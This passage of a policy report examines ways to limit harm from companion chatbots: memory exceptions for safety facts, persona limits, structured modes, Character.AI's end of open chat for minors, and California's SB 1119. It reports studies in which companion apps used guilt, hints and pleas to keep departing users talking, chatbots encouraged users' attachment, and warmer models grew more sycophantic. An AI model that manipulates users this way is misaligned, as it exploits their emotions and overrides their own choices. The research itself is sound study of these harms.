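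An exception that draws on chats requires less of the child, but the software has to decide which remarks are safety facts. An allergy clearly is one, and "I get sad when Mum is away" might be. If the product keeps every remark of that second kind, it soon rebuilds the profile that the reset was supposed to remove. A form with fixed fields that the parent fills in avoids this problem.

Either exception still relies on the model to use the fact. In PersistBench's 100 cases where a memory was helpful, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of it in 2% and GPT-4o in 53%. Filtering memories by similarity to the request would make this worse, since a request for a dipping sauce doesn't closely resemble a note about a swollen throat. The product should include the allergy in every chat, and the developer should test whether the model acts on it.

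Comparing the harm of wrongly keeping a note with the harm of forgetting it can help decide what belongs in the exception. If the product wrongly remembers an allergy, perhaps because the girl was talking about her brother, she needlessly avoids satay. If it forgets a real one, she could die. A note that she believes her medicine is poisoning her is more dangerous to keep than to forget, because a model that treats the belief as fact could encourage her to stop taking the medicine. The belief should not pass into a new chat as a fact about her health, although a warning that she may be refusing treatment might belong in a separate safety record like OpenAI's summaries.

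For a children's product, the best option is probably a parent's form with a standing question as a backup. The product can then keep the record of the girl's allergy and clear the rest of the conversation each day, including her opinions, moods and shared jokes with the chatbot. Guo and colleagues' distinction between using and mentioning a memory also applies here. The chatbot can leave peanuts out of a recipe or warn her about satay, but it has no reason to bring up her allergy when she asks for a story about a dragon.

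## Limiting personas and relationship-like behaviour

A persona limit rules out some of the characters a chatbot can play and some of the ways it can bond with the user, whatever they are talking about. It directly addresses behaviour such as telling a user "I love you", which a chatbot can do even if it remembers nothing.

### What a persona limit can restrict

The table gives an invented example of each behaviour and something similar that a sensible rule would still allow.

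| Behaviour | Example | What the rule should still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of feeling | "Your good news made me so happy" | Congratulations on the good news |
| Romantic roles | The chatbot plays the user's boyfriend | Advice about a real boyfriend |
| Named characters | "Marco", a musician with moods and a past | A historical figure in a school lesson |
| Flattery | "Nobody understands people the way you do" | Praise for work that deserves it |
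| Unprompted emotional questions | "Are you upset with me?" | A question about safety after a hint of self-harm |
| Pleas when the user leaves | "Stay, I'll be lonely" | Concern when a goodbye sounds like a suicide note |

A chatbot can also build a bond by going along with what the user says. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) scored chatbots on seven relationship-like behaviours, several of which are responses to the user, such as returning affection or accepting the role of a substitute for other people. In one simulated chat, a Grok model told a user, "Yes, come to me first". A rule that covers only what the chatbot initiates would miss such replies.

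Named characters are the easiest to restrict, because a developer can remove them from the product's menu. But a user who can type freely can still describe a character and ask the chatbot to play it. The other rules depend on the content of the replies, and developers can enforce them through instructions, training or checks on the output.

Instructions prevented most romantic and sexual failures in SAFE-Teen, but users can ask a chatbot to act against them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated users who asked a chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation. When users asked for less warmth from a chatbot instructed to be warm, its score for relationship-seeking behaviour (behaviour that builds a bond) fell by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale. This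 shows that a user's request can easily change a persona set by instruction. However, a persona limit has to withstand requests for more warmth, and an outright ban may hold better than a description of style.

Training may limit relationship-like behaviour more reliably. Singh and colleagues had a language model play users who grew steadily more attached to a chatbot, in 800 conversations with eight models from four companies. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much the chatbot encouraged the attachment, average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model. Large and small models from the same company behaved alike, but the companies differed greatly, so Singh and colleagues suspect that training matters more than size. The two AI judges ranked the models almost identically, but one found a sevenfold gap between the highest and lowest averages and the other a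 2.4-fold gap. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of training, but it shows that some general-purpose chatbots already resist this kind of pressure much better than others.

An output check can catch declarations of love that the instructions and training fail to prevent, but it may also delete a line of dialogue from a novelist's draft.

Persona limits are the format restriction closest to content filtering, because all three methods have to interpret language. Unlike a time limit, a persona limit leaves the chatbot available at any hour.

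### A month with warm and cold chatbots

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, also ran a trial that randomly assigned people to chatbots with different personas. Because instructions fail so easily, they set the personas by changing the model's internals instead.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and processes them in layers. The researchers collected about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with one that avoided any relationship, and used them to train a list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding the vector at one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes relationship-avoiding replies more likely. Multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller number strengthens or weakens the effect. Simulated users could barely shift a persona set this way.

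The researchers used this dial to create five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with settings from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unchanged) to +1 (very warm). Higher settings produced more humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment.

In the main study, 2,026 British adults each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier sessions. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered further questions a month later.

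The two warm versions increased every questionnaire measure of attachment compared with the two cold ones. On scales from 0 to 100, separation distress (measured as sadness when each week's conversations ended) was 6.04 points higher, reliance was 2.71 points higher, and the wish for future AI companionship was 5.83 points higher. Among people who had only one conversation, the persona had no detectable effect on that wish a month later.

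People grew more attached to the warm chatbots even as the novelty wore off. After the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Meanwhile, separation distress rose in every group, and faster with the warm versions.

#### The peak at moderate warmth

Attachment was highest at +0.5. Participants seem to have found the warmest version, +1, excessive, and Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human.

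A partial persona limit could therefore increase attachment, for example if a companion app tones down an effusive character to a pleasantly warm one. Making an ordinary chatbot less warm, however, should reduce attachment. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and found that the median 2025 release behaved like Llama at a setting of 0.27, which is below the peak.

However, removing some warmth from an ordinary assistant might reduce separation distress only slightly. The trial's 6.04-point difference was between warm chatbots and deliberately cold ones, whose settings were on average 1.5 units apart. Moving a typical 2025 model from 0.27 to 0 covers 18% of that distance. If the effect were linear, separation distress would fall by about 1.1 points out of 100. The actual relationship isn't linear, so this is only a rough estimate.

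#### No gain in wellbeing, and no measured harm

Participants felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. The persona had no detectable effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations.

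This result weakens both the argument that warm chatbots are good for people and the case for restricting them. If a month with a warm persona left average emotional health no worse than a month with a cold one, limiting personas would not have improved it over that month. But the trial covered brief daily use by the general population, and a few vulnerable people could fare much worse without noticeably changing the average.

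Kirk and colleagues looked for people at risk by tracking how much each participant liked the chatbot and how sad they were when conversations ended. About 23% liked it less over time but became sadder to leave it, which the researchers consider a possible sign of dependency. They estimated that warm personas produced one more such case for every 23 people than cold personas did. The estimate rose to one more for every 11 when they compared a warm persona and emotional topics with a cold persona and politics. These figures include people whose liking fell and sadness rose only slightly, so they shouldn't be read as rates of addiction.

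### Why the topic mattered more for reliance

The choice of topic increased reliance about three times as much as the persona did. The table compares the two effects. All rows except the last are in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Warm rather than cold persona | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Wish for future AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.50 |
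| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.01 | +5.42 |
| Helpfulness | no detectable effect | −4.34 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | no detectable effect | −0.06 |

Part of the difference in reliance probably comes from how the researchers measured it. They asked whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. Someone who talks about a difficult sister gets much more advice to act on than someone who debates housing policy. A higher score can also mean that the chatbot was useful.

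Limiting a chatbot's persona leaves a major source of reliance in place, because someone can still take their problems first to a chatbot that never claims to have feelings. To prevent that, a developer would have to restrict emotional conversations, which is content filtering and would turn away people who have nobody else to ask. The trial did not test such refusals, since participants in the political group had a different subject to discuss from the start.

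The emotional group's slightly worse emotional health may reflect a missed benefit rather than damage. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics for a month improved, while those who discussed emotional topics didn't change. But participants weren't randomly assigned to studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

The MIT and OpenAI trial seems to show the opposite, since personal conversations tended to make participants less dependent. However, it compared personal topics with open-ended chat rather than political debate, and it measured distress and loss of control rather than whether people used the chatbot's advice.

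Persona had the larger effect on what people thought the chatbot was. After a month with a warm version, participants were 4.93 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious and has feelings, although most still doubted it. A rule against chatbots claiming to have feelings is therefore easier to justify as a way to prevent false beliefs than to reduce reliance. Such beliefs matter most for people like the users whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, who thought that a developer might erase a conscious companion.

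### Memory and the impression of being known

Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered them, rating its memory at 83.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 33.0 when it had none. Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. But it made them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (+2.98 points) and AI in general as more conscious (+4.53).

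These results agree with the DeepMind trial, in which five days of memory did not detectably increase closeness. They also suggest that this may be because a chatbot that sounds personally invested can seem to know someone without having stored anything about them. Even without memory, people rated the warm versions 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones. A developer who turns off memory but keeps a warm persona may therefore change the user's experience less than expected.

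### Attachment carried over to a plain chatbot

Users who already have an AI companion may respond to a restricted chatbot much as they do to their companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 users of Replika or Character.AI to talk once a week for four weeks to a generic chatbot with no name, backstory or personality. Participants first rated their own companion on 22 measures, including how capable it seemed, how much they disclosed to it and how attached they felt, and later rated the generic chatbot on the same measures.

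On every measure, people's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of the new chatbot. The two sets of ratings moved apart in the second week, but began to converge on most measures from the third. By the fourth week, attachment to the new chatbot was no longer detectably lower than attachment to the companion. Participants' bond with the new chatbot was still less intense, and they expected to miss it less if they lost it.

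The study did not test a strict persona limit. The researchers told the chatbot that it was "an AI companion", and it remembered earlier sessions. Only 84 people completed the fourth week, and those who had engaged less were more likely to drop out, so some of the convergence may be due to who stayed. Some people may also give high ratings to any chatbot. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the associations they found can't establish a cause.

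In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the people who became more attached tended to do so with any version of the AI. Heavy users of AI scored 11.4 points higher on separation distress and 19.9 points higher on the wish for future companionship than people who had rarely or never used it. Both differences are larger than the effects of persona. The researchers also ran 104 tests of whether any group was especially sensitive to a warm persona combined with emotional topics, and found no reliable differences.

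Limiting the personas a chatbot can adopt may help people who haven't yet formed a relationship with one more than people who have. Someone whose companion chatbot can no longer play a romantic partner may expect the same relationship from the plain assistant that replaces it, or from another company's general-purpose chatbot.

### Pleas when the user leaves

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what companion apps do when someone says goodbye. They held 200 short conversations with each of six apps, using a language model to write the user's side. After four exchanges, the simulated user said it was leaving.

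When users said goodbye to five of the six apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep them talking. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included the app claiming to suffer when left alone, demanding an answer, hinting that it had more to tell, describing an attempt to physically hold the user back and ignoring the goodbye. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so an app can offer support without them.

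To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six scripted replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
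|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did, but enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to send more messages after any of the manipulative replies. Many also stayed out of politeness. About three-quarters of those who sent at least one more message repeated that they wanted to leave.

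In a third experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. Capping conversation length would therefore probably not weaken it, since people who have talked to a chatbot only briefly are just as curious about what it has left to say.

Companies also can't rely on customers to object to the most effective tactic, the hint. People who read the clingy or coercive replies said they would be more likely to abandon the app, but those who read the hint were no more likely to say this than those who read the neutral reply. A company that tracks complaints and cancellations might therefore remove the other tactics and keep the hint.

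The experiments don't show that these replies cause dependence, because the extra time was short and participants had only just met the chatbot. But the case for banning them is unusually strong, since a ban takes away nothing that users enjoyed and protects their decision to leave. It would also make daily limits and suggested breaks easier to follow, because the companion would no longer beg users to stay.

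Such a ban is also fairly easy to enforce. De Freitas and colleagues searched chatbot conversations for 60 common farewell expressions. They found them in 11.5% of conversations with Flourish and 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and the share was higher in longer conversations. A product could use a similar list to trigger a plain, prewritten farewell. The list would miss unusual goodbyes, and the product would still need to check content so that it could make an exception for people at risk of suicide, for whom "goodbye" may signal suicidal intent.

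### The cost of a colder persona

A chatbot that shows no warmth might discourage people from admitting they are in trouble or taking its advice to get help. The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers some evidence on disclosure. Participants felt 2.47 points less comfortable sharing personal information with the cold versions than with the warm ones. The difference is small compared with the average of 68.2 across all groups, and sharing less also protects privacy. The cold versions also made participants feel much less understood, by 10.34 points.

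Kirk and colleagues didn't report whether the persona affected help-seeking. A small average difference in disclosure could also hide a larger one among people with suicidal thoughts, for whom disclosing even once may matter a great deal. The objection is therefore plausible but largely untested, and it matters most for products that people turn to in distress.

At the end of the month, participants could say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately for the same pay, and 44% chose to say goodbye. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other versions. This suggests that extreme formality has a drawback that moderate reserve avoids, but it doesn't show that a cold goodbye harmed anyone, because participants were rating their feelings about the chatbot.

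Some of the drawbacks may also fade. Participants found the cold versions increasingly engaging over the month and rated them as helpful as the warm ones throughout. But the researchers paid them to return every day, whereas users of a real product could switch to a warmer competitor. Users who already have an AI companion may also be distressed when its character changes.

A cooler persona may also give more honest answers, and so better advice, even to users who feel less understood. When Kirk and colleagues tested the model on standard benchmarks, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 (cooler) to 88.6% at +1.5 (warmer). Participants experienced a narrower range of settings.

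A developer could design a chatbot that speaks kindly and asks whether someone is safe, but doesn't claim to have feelings or a life of its own. The trial didn't test this design. Its steering vector turned friendliness, humour, self-disclosure and simulated emotion up or down together, so the results can't show which of them caused the attachment, or whether removing only the claims of feeling would reduce attachment while keeping people willing to talk.

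## Replacing open chat with structured modes

A persona rule relies on the model following it every time a user asks for more affection. A structured mode gives users fewer chances to ask by limiting them to set steps, choices or tasks. The harms it prevents depend on how much of the conversation developers leave open.

### How much the user can type

The strictest mode offers only fixed choices. In a branching story, for example, the user taps one of a few options to continue the plot. Users can't type their own messages, so they can't confide a secret, ask the product to say "I love you" or get it to agree that the neighbours are sending signals.

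A developer can also check a branching story thoroughly if the branches rejoin. Ten decisions with three options each produce 59,049 possible routes, but if every option leads to the same next decision, the developer has only 30 short passages to check. If a language model writes new passages for each reader, nobody can check them in advance, so the product still needs a content filter on its output.

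In a scripted dialogue, users answer in their own words while a program controls the order of the steps. In a guided exercise, for example, the user might describe what happened, then what they concluded from it, and then consider whether another explanation fits. A language model words each question to suit the last answer. The program moves on after a set number of exchanges or when the user has finished a step, so the conversation can't keep returning to one grievance for hours. Within a step, however, the model's replies can still affirm a false belief.

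A single-task chat keeps the open text box but limits the model to one job, such as teaching algebra. Developers usually set this limit through instructions, so in practice it is a content filter. Few people open an algebra tutor to talk about a break-up, so personal conversations are less likely to start, but the text box still allows them.

### The same message in four products

Suppose a 15-year-old in a library at closing time wants to write, "My dad's drinking again and I'm scared to go home."

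| Product | What happens to her message | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Branching story | She can't type it, and chooses instead whether the heroine hides, runs or finds a friend | Nobody learns that she is afraid |
| Scripted breathing exercise | She types it when the program asks what is on her mind, and the model writes a kind sentence before the first breath | The program continues as if she had mentioned an exam |
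| Algebra tutor | The model reads it and should leave the algebra to ask whether she is safe | It replies that it can only help with algebra |
| Open chat | The model can ask questions, suggest people to call and keep talking | She confides in it every night instead of in an adult who could act |

The branching story gives her the least chance to become attached to a chatbot, but also the least chance to tell anyone she is in danger. A permanent "I need help" button would partly solve this without software interpreting her words, but she would have to recognize that she needs help. In the scripted exercise, a safety check must run before the program chooses the next step and must be able to stop the script.

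Limiting a chat to fiction protects users much less than replacing the text box with a menu. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) describes how the teenager at the centre of a 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI played a fantasy character of his own and the roleplay extended into deeply personal matters. He could have started that conversation under a rule that allowed only fantasy.

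### Character.AI ends open chat for minors

Character.AI made the best-known switch from open chat to a structured mode. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit.

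The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to Futurism. That concern is the main argument for restricting format, but the company had other reasons to act. It faced several lawsuits over harm to young users, at least one connected to a suicide, and the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it and six other companies. The decision is therefore weak evidence that open chat itself caused the harm.

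The initial two-hour limit was generous. Blake and colleagues cite one company figure of 75 minutes of average daily use and another of about two hours. If teenagers used it about as much as everyone else, the limit would have interrupted the heaviest users but few others until the company lowered it.

#### Stories

Character.ai replaced chat with creative features, including videos, streams and a new format called Stories. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes how Stories works. The user picks two or three characters and a genre, then chooses a premise or has the product generate one. The plot moves through illustrated scenes with fixed decision points, each offering three options. Users can replay a story with different decisions and share the endings with friends.

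The characters that teenagers used to talk to remain, but teenagers can no longer write their own messages to them. TechRadar's reviewer found the format a bit restrictive and suggested that the company might need something between three options and unrestricted chat. Such a compromise would probably bring back a text box and the need to judge what users write.

Minors could still read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. This may have made losing open chat easier for them.

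Lawyers for the families suing the company cautiously welcomed the change. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project called it a good first step, but told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy while doing so. Jain also warned about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent, and pointed out that adults would still use the features that had encouraged this dependence.

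#### Finding the minors

A structured mode for teenagers protects only those the product identifies as teenagers. Character.AI said it would combine its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as the identity-checking service Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. EMARKETER reported that the company at first estimated age partly from the kinds of characters users chose.

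Suppose a service has 20 million users, a tenth of them minors, and its model identifies 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The service then moves 1.6 million minors into the structured mode and leaves 400,000 in open chat. It also restricts 900,000 adults, who make up 36% of all restricted users. Because those adults have a reason to prove their age and regain access, while the 400,000 minors have no reason to correct the mistake, the remaining errors will mostly be minors in open chat.

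#### What happened afterwards

The public figures do not appear to include before-and-after data on teenagers' use, distress or self-harm, or error rates for the age checks.

When the change was announced, SiliconANGLE (2025) projected that the company would lose about 10% of its 20 million users, which treated losing chat as the same thing as leaving the app. A year later, a court notice from state attorneys general still cited more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If that figure was current, the service as a whole had not collapsed. But the figure may have been old, and totals this rough could hide the departure of every teenager.

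*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts belong to people registered as minors. This figure doesn't measure teenagers' use since the ban. An account can stay registered long after its owner stops using it, and a teenager who registered as an adult isn't counted.

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the age checks and the end of open chat among changes that companion services had made or planned, but its findings describe their practices from July to September 2025, before the ban. American states have been more critical. They consider the limits on minors incomplete and open to circumvention, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), but that announcement gives no estimate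 of how many minors get around them.

The states also worry that a new owner could reverse the limits, because Character.AI adopted them voluntarily. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it said it would keep the platform running while it looked for a buyer and would close it if it received no suitable bid. It scheduled an auction for 1 December. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the terms, arguing among other things that the platform can't be sold without the safeguards that state laws require.

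Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that in court filings Character.ai attributed its bankruptcy partly to legal costs but described the business as unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy is therefore not good evidence that ending teenage chat ruined the company.

Even good data on teenagers' use would be hard to interpret, because Character.AI introduced a shrinking time limit, age checks, new entertainment features and the ban on open chat within a few weeks. Spending less time on the app could have reduced teenagers' distress, and suddenly losing a companion could have increased it, regardless of any effect from the structured mode that replaced open chat.

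### A breakup chatbot with four phases

Researchers have better evidence on products that were structured from the start. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot called *overit*, which holds a single conversation of about 20 minutes with someone who has been through a break-up. The conversation follows a script, but the wording is generated, and users can type or speak freely.

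The conversation has four phases. The chatbot first asks about the break-up and looks for harsh conclusions, such as "I'm not good enough". It then picks one of these beliefs and examines the evidence for and against it. Next, it asks "what if" questions that lead to other explanations, and finally it helps the user put into words what has changed. The program decides when to change phases mainly by counting exchanges ("turns" in the paper), and it ends the session after at most 18. It can't leave the second phase until it has identified a central belief.

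To enforce this, the product calls a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twice for each user message. One call writes the reply using instructions for the current phase only. The other reviews the last three exchanges and marks whether the user has reached each of five milestones, such as seriously considering another explanation. Menzel and colleagues separated the tasks because models follow instructions less reliably when given more of them, and because a model told both to comfort and to challenge someone tends to only comfort them.

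Researchers randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and United Kingdom either to a session with the chatbot or to surveys alone. The table shows how far scores fell on a 16-question scale of breakup distress. Both groups started at about 35 or 36 points.

| | Chatbot | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 121 | 133 |
| People who answered after 7 days | 79 | 92 |
| Average fall after 7 days | 9.23 points | 3.68 points |
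| Share with any improvement after 7 days | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| Average fall after about a month | 9.84 points | 7.26 points |

The difference after a week was 0.70 standard deviations, which is large for one conversation. After a month it had shrunk to 0.26, mostly because the survey group kept improving. The chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

A third of participants didn't answer the seven-day follow-up. If those who disliked the chatbot were more likely to drop out, the benefit is smaller than it looks. The average participant's relationship had ended almost 18 months earlier, so the result may not apply to someone whose relationship has just ended.

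#### Was it the structure?

The trial can't resolve this question, as Menzel and colleagues acknowledge, because the comparison group had no conversation. People may have felt better because they told their story to something that responded, spent 20 minutes thinking about it or expected the app to work. In addition, only participants with the chatbot saw their own distress score, presented as a "breakup recovery score".

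One exploratory result suggests that challenging beliefs mattered. People who used the chatbot were much more likely to report a sudden insight, and these insights statistically accounted for about a third of the benefit. But people who felt better after the session may have been more willing to report one.

The effects of the narrow topic, the brief session and the instructions are harder to separate here than in most products, since the phases work by giving the model better instructions at the right moment. A useful comparison would be an ordinary chatbot given all four sets of instructions at once, with the same topic and the same 18 exchanges. Any difference in results would then come from the program's control over the order. Menzel and colleagues instead propose a comparison with a supportive chatbot that doesn't challenge beliefs, which would test the therapy rather than the script.

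The trial also didn't measure emotional dependence or harmful escalation. A single session leaves little time for dependence to develop, but 18 exchanges are enough for escalation, since Weilnhammer and colleagues observed it in conversations of at most ten. The phases and the model's replies, rather than the cap, would have to protect a vulnerable user.

Participants rated the chatbot highly for empathy and trust, so the script didn't make it feel cold. They mostly complained about long replies, being asked several questions at once, and the pace. Some found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, while others valued it.

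### Tutors that give hints

In tutoring, a chatbot can do harm by giving students the answer. Bastani and colleagues tested this in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Students practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chat, with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints, or with only their notes and textbook. They then took an exam without any of these.

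| Practice with | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving GPT-4 | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

GPT-4 is long obsolete, so the exact figures are only of historical interest. The comparison is still useful because, unlike the breakup trial, it compared two chatbots directly. The version that gave hints avoided the damage to exam results, but its users were no better at mathematics than students who had practised with a textbook.

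Both versions had an open text box, and students had the same time to practise with each. The difference was that the hint-giving version received the correct solution to each problem, teachers' advice about common mistakes, and an instruction not to reveal the answer. The plain version had none of this and made many errors. The trial therefore supports giving a chatbot good instructions and checked solutions, but it doesn't show that restricting what students can type would help.

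Later trials have produced better results, but they used different comparisons. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard students learn one physics topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group work. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The tutor took them through each problem one step at a time, using solutions the teachers had written, so its structure may well have helped. But they also worked alone and at their own pace with the tutor, which could explain much of the gain over the class.

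*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message before a pupil saw it and approved 76.4% with almost no changes. Pupils with LearnLM later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had chatted with a human tutor alone. Both groups had conversations, so this result is about who drafted the messages. Having a human check every message was also a strong safeguard that few products could afford.

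### Scripted and open mental health chatbots

Early mental health chatbots such as Woebot relied mainly on dialogue that staff had written in advance. These scripts prevented the software from inventing dangerous advice but often made the conversation stilted. If these products worked because of their tight scripts, newer chatbots that generate their own replies should do worse.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health and well-being* (Li et al., 2023) found larger improvements in trials of generative chatbots than in trials of other chatbots. This doesn't establish that generative chatbots work better, because the comparison was across separate trials, which also differed in their participants, the length of treatment and what the comparison group received. For example, participants who are very distressed when they join a trial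 have more room to improve.

A randomised comparison within one trial is more informative. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), Campellone and colleagues assigned adults to a rules-based chatbot or a generative one for two weeks to find out whether the generative version was safe and what people thought of it. The trial was too short and exploratory to establish which version would reduce depression more or leave more people dependent after a year.

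Menzel and colleagues also point to Therabot, a fully generative therapy chatbot that reduced depression over four weeks in a randomised trial. So a chatbot can help people without following a fixed script. But a research team trained Therabot for therapy, and its success doesn't guarantee that a general-purpose companion with an open text box and no clinical supervision would also help.

Narrowing the topic can also change how people relate to a chatbot, even when they still type freely, as the MIT and OpenAI trial showed. If attachment falls after a developer introduces a structured mode, the change of topic alone may therefore explain the drop.

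### What users lose

Blake and colleagues studied the posts of 4,172 members of Character.AI's official Discord server, where users talk to one another. Half were aged 13 to 17, and 59% had created characters of their own. Members used the chatbots to manage their emotions, experiment creatively and explore who they were.

A branching story preserves part of the creative use, since a teenager can still choose a cast and a plot. It is much less useful for rehearsing a difficult conversation, or for trying out a different name or gender where nobody from school is watching. A menu contains only the identities its designers thought of. These users were some of the service's most engaged, so a typical teenager may lose less, but they are also the people a ban affects most.

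Blake and colleagues warn that adults often mistake young people's play for distress or harm. They mention a classifier that frequently labelled Dungeons & Dragons roleplay as harmful content. A developer who counts every dark story as a near miss will overestimate how much danger a structured mode removes.

Open chat also lets people reveal danger when nobody has asked about it. How much this protects them depends on the reply. The chatbots in SAFE-Teen often missed indirect signs of suicide risk, so a teenager who gives only hints may lose less protection than it seems when the text box is removed. Someone like the girl in the library loses more, because she states the problem plainly and might get a useful answer.

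A developer can recover some of these disclosures by asking directly. A structured mode could regularly ask a multiple-choice question such as "Do you feel safe at home?" and offer a route to human help. Asking this way reaches people who would never have raised the subject, but it works only for dangers the designers anticipated. For example, a child whose coach is sending her strange messages might truthfully answer that she feels safe at home.

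Structure also makes a chatbot less useful for ordinary tasks. A tutor that accepts only a number records that a student answered 20 instead of 14 for 2 + 3 × 4, but not that she added before multiplying. With a text box, she could explain her reasoning and find the mistake herself. The developer could instead offer a list of common errors to choose from, which would cover this student but not one with an unusual misunderstanding.

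## What the laws of 2025 and 2026 require

Character.AI ended open chat for minors by choice, and a new owner could bring it back, but a law is harder to reverse. In 2026, California and New York passed laws on chatbots for users under 18. California's law limits time, memory and notifications by default and lets parents change the settings, while New York's bans twelve features outright.

### California's default limits

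Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text.

The law covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of an earlier version.

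By default, the operator (the company that makes the chatbot available) must limit a child to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. It must also turn off persistent memory and push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings, through a linked account. A 17-year-old whose parents never link an account keeps the two-hour limit until adulthood.

The one-hour limit may achieve little by itself, because the law doesn't define a continuous session or set a minimum break. A product that lets a child start again after a minute's pause would arguably comply until the child reached the two-hour limit.

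The memory rule bars the operator from using earlier conversations in later ones, except for information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply preferences. However, 16- and 17-year-olds can continue a saved chat, as long as the operator doesn't use saved chats to build a lasting profile of them. Since this exception covers only older teenagers, letting a 14-year-old continue yesterday's chat may count as persistent memory.

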